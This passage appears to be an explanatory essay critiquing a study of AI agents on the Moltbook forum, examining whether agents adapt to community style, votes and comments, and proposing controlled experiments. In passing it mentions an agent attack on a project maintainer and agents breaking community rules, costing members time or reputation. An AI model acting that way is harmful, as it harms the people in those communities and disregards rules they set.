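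To see whether agents moved towards the community, the researchers took every agent with at least ten posts and split its posts into an earlier and a later half. They then calculated:

movement = similarity of the later half to the community average − similarity of the earlier half to the community average

An agent whose similarity to the community rose from 0.50 to 0.56 would score 0.06. The scores centred on zero, so agents were as likely to move away from the community as towards it.

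The measure reflects what agents write about more than how they write. An agent that always posts about cooking could pick up every local expression, and the measure would hardly change. The study of beer-review forums, which did find that newcomers adapted, measured wording and followed users for their whole time as members, while the Moltbook data cover only 12 days.

Li, Li and Zhou also report that the most active agents changed least, but some of that pattern would appear even if no agent changed at all. Suppose any two posts by the same agent have a similarity of 0.3. If each half contains *m* posts, the averages of the two halves have a similarity of about:

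0.3*m* / (1 + 0.3(*m* − 1))

With ten posts in total, the value is 0.68, so the agent seems to have drifted by 0.32. With 100 posts, the value is 0.96 and the apparent drift is only 0.04. The researchers acknowledge that small samples may affect this result. Shuffling each agent's posts before splitting them would show how much drift to expect by chance.

They did include a comparison of this kind when they tested whether agents respond to votes. They took ten posts in a row by one agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked which group the agent's next ten posts resembled more than the current ten did:

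net progress = increase in distance from the low-scoring posts − increase in distance from the high-scoring posts

If the distance from the low-scoring posts rises by 0.03 and the distance from the high-scoring posts falls by 0.05, net progress is 0.08. The researchers then shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real results looked almost the same as the shuffled ones, for both meaning and wording. This is good evidence that votes had little effect on what these agents wrote next. The study has no record of what each agent read, so we can't tell whether the agents ignored the votes or never saw them.

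The last test checked whether commenting on another agent's post changed what an agent wrote afterwards. The researchers compared that post with 20 posts the agent wrote before commenting and 20 it wrote after. As a baseline, they did the same with random same-day posts that the agent hadn't commented on. Commenting made no visible difference to the meaning or wording of later posts.

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that agents "interact without listening", but their test doesn't support a claim that strong. An agent could read a post about gardening, write a helpful reply, and then go back to its usual subject, and the test would show no influence. Many people on human forums do the same, and the study doesn't apply its measures to a human forum. The paper's conference page has a short description saying that the agents showed human-like socialization, the opposite of what the paper found.

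The data also include accounts that hardly resemble newcomers to a group. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of all comments, and the busiest posted 166,624, or about one every six seconds for 12 days. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also describes a "huge amount" of human activity posing as AI, and Shambaugh cites an estimate of 54%. The researchers treat every account as an agent, so their averages may mix agents that don't adapt with people posing as AI.

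Agents that did read the community's posts may still not have remembered them. The default OpenClaw setup starts each session afresh and relies on files the agent can edit to keep information between sessions. If an agent never records how others post, it will keep writing in the style set by its model and personality file. An agent with a better memory might adapt, even with the same model.

### Adding controls to field data

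Real communities can reveal behaviour that testers didn't think to look for, such as the attack on the maintainer. Their rules also serve real purposes, and members may lose time or reputation when an agent breaks them. But the agents and their operators choose which communities to join, and nobody observes the same agent in a second community that differs only in its convention.

Rule changes offer a partial substitute. Suppose agents send a project 20 requests a month for beginners' problems, and the number falls to 8 after the project bans them. If the number also falls from 20 to 16 in similar projects without a ban, the ban probably prevented about eight requests a month. This estimate assumes that, without the ban, the number would have fallen by the same amount in the first project as in the others. The estimate would be stronger if several projects introduced the ban at different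 times.

Moltbook's owners could run a true experiment by showing vote counts to only a random half of the agents. If only those agents' posts became more like their earlier high-scoring ones, the votes would be the likely cause. The owners could also create several discussion areas with opposite posting customs and assign new agents to them at random.

In either setting, researchers would need logs of what the agents read and what their operators told them. Without these logs, they couldn't distinguish an agent that stopped submitting requests because it found the new rule from one whose operator read the rule and sent the agent elsewhere.
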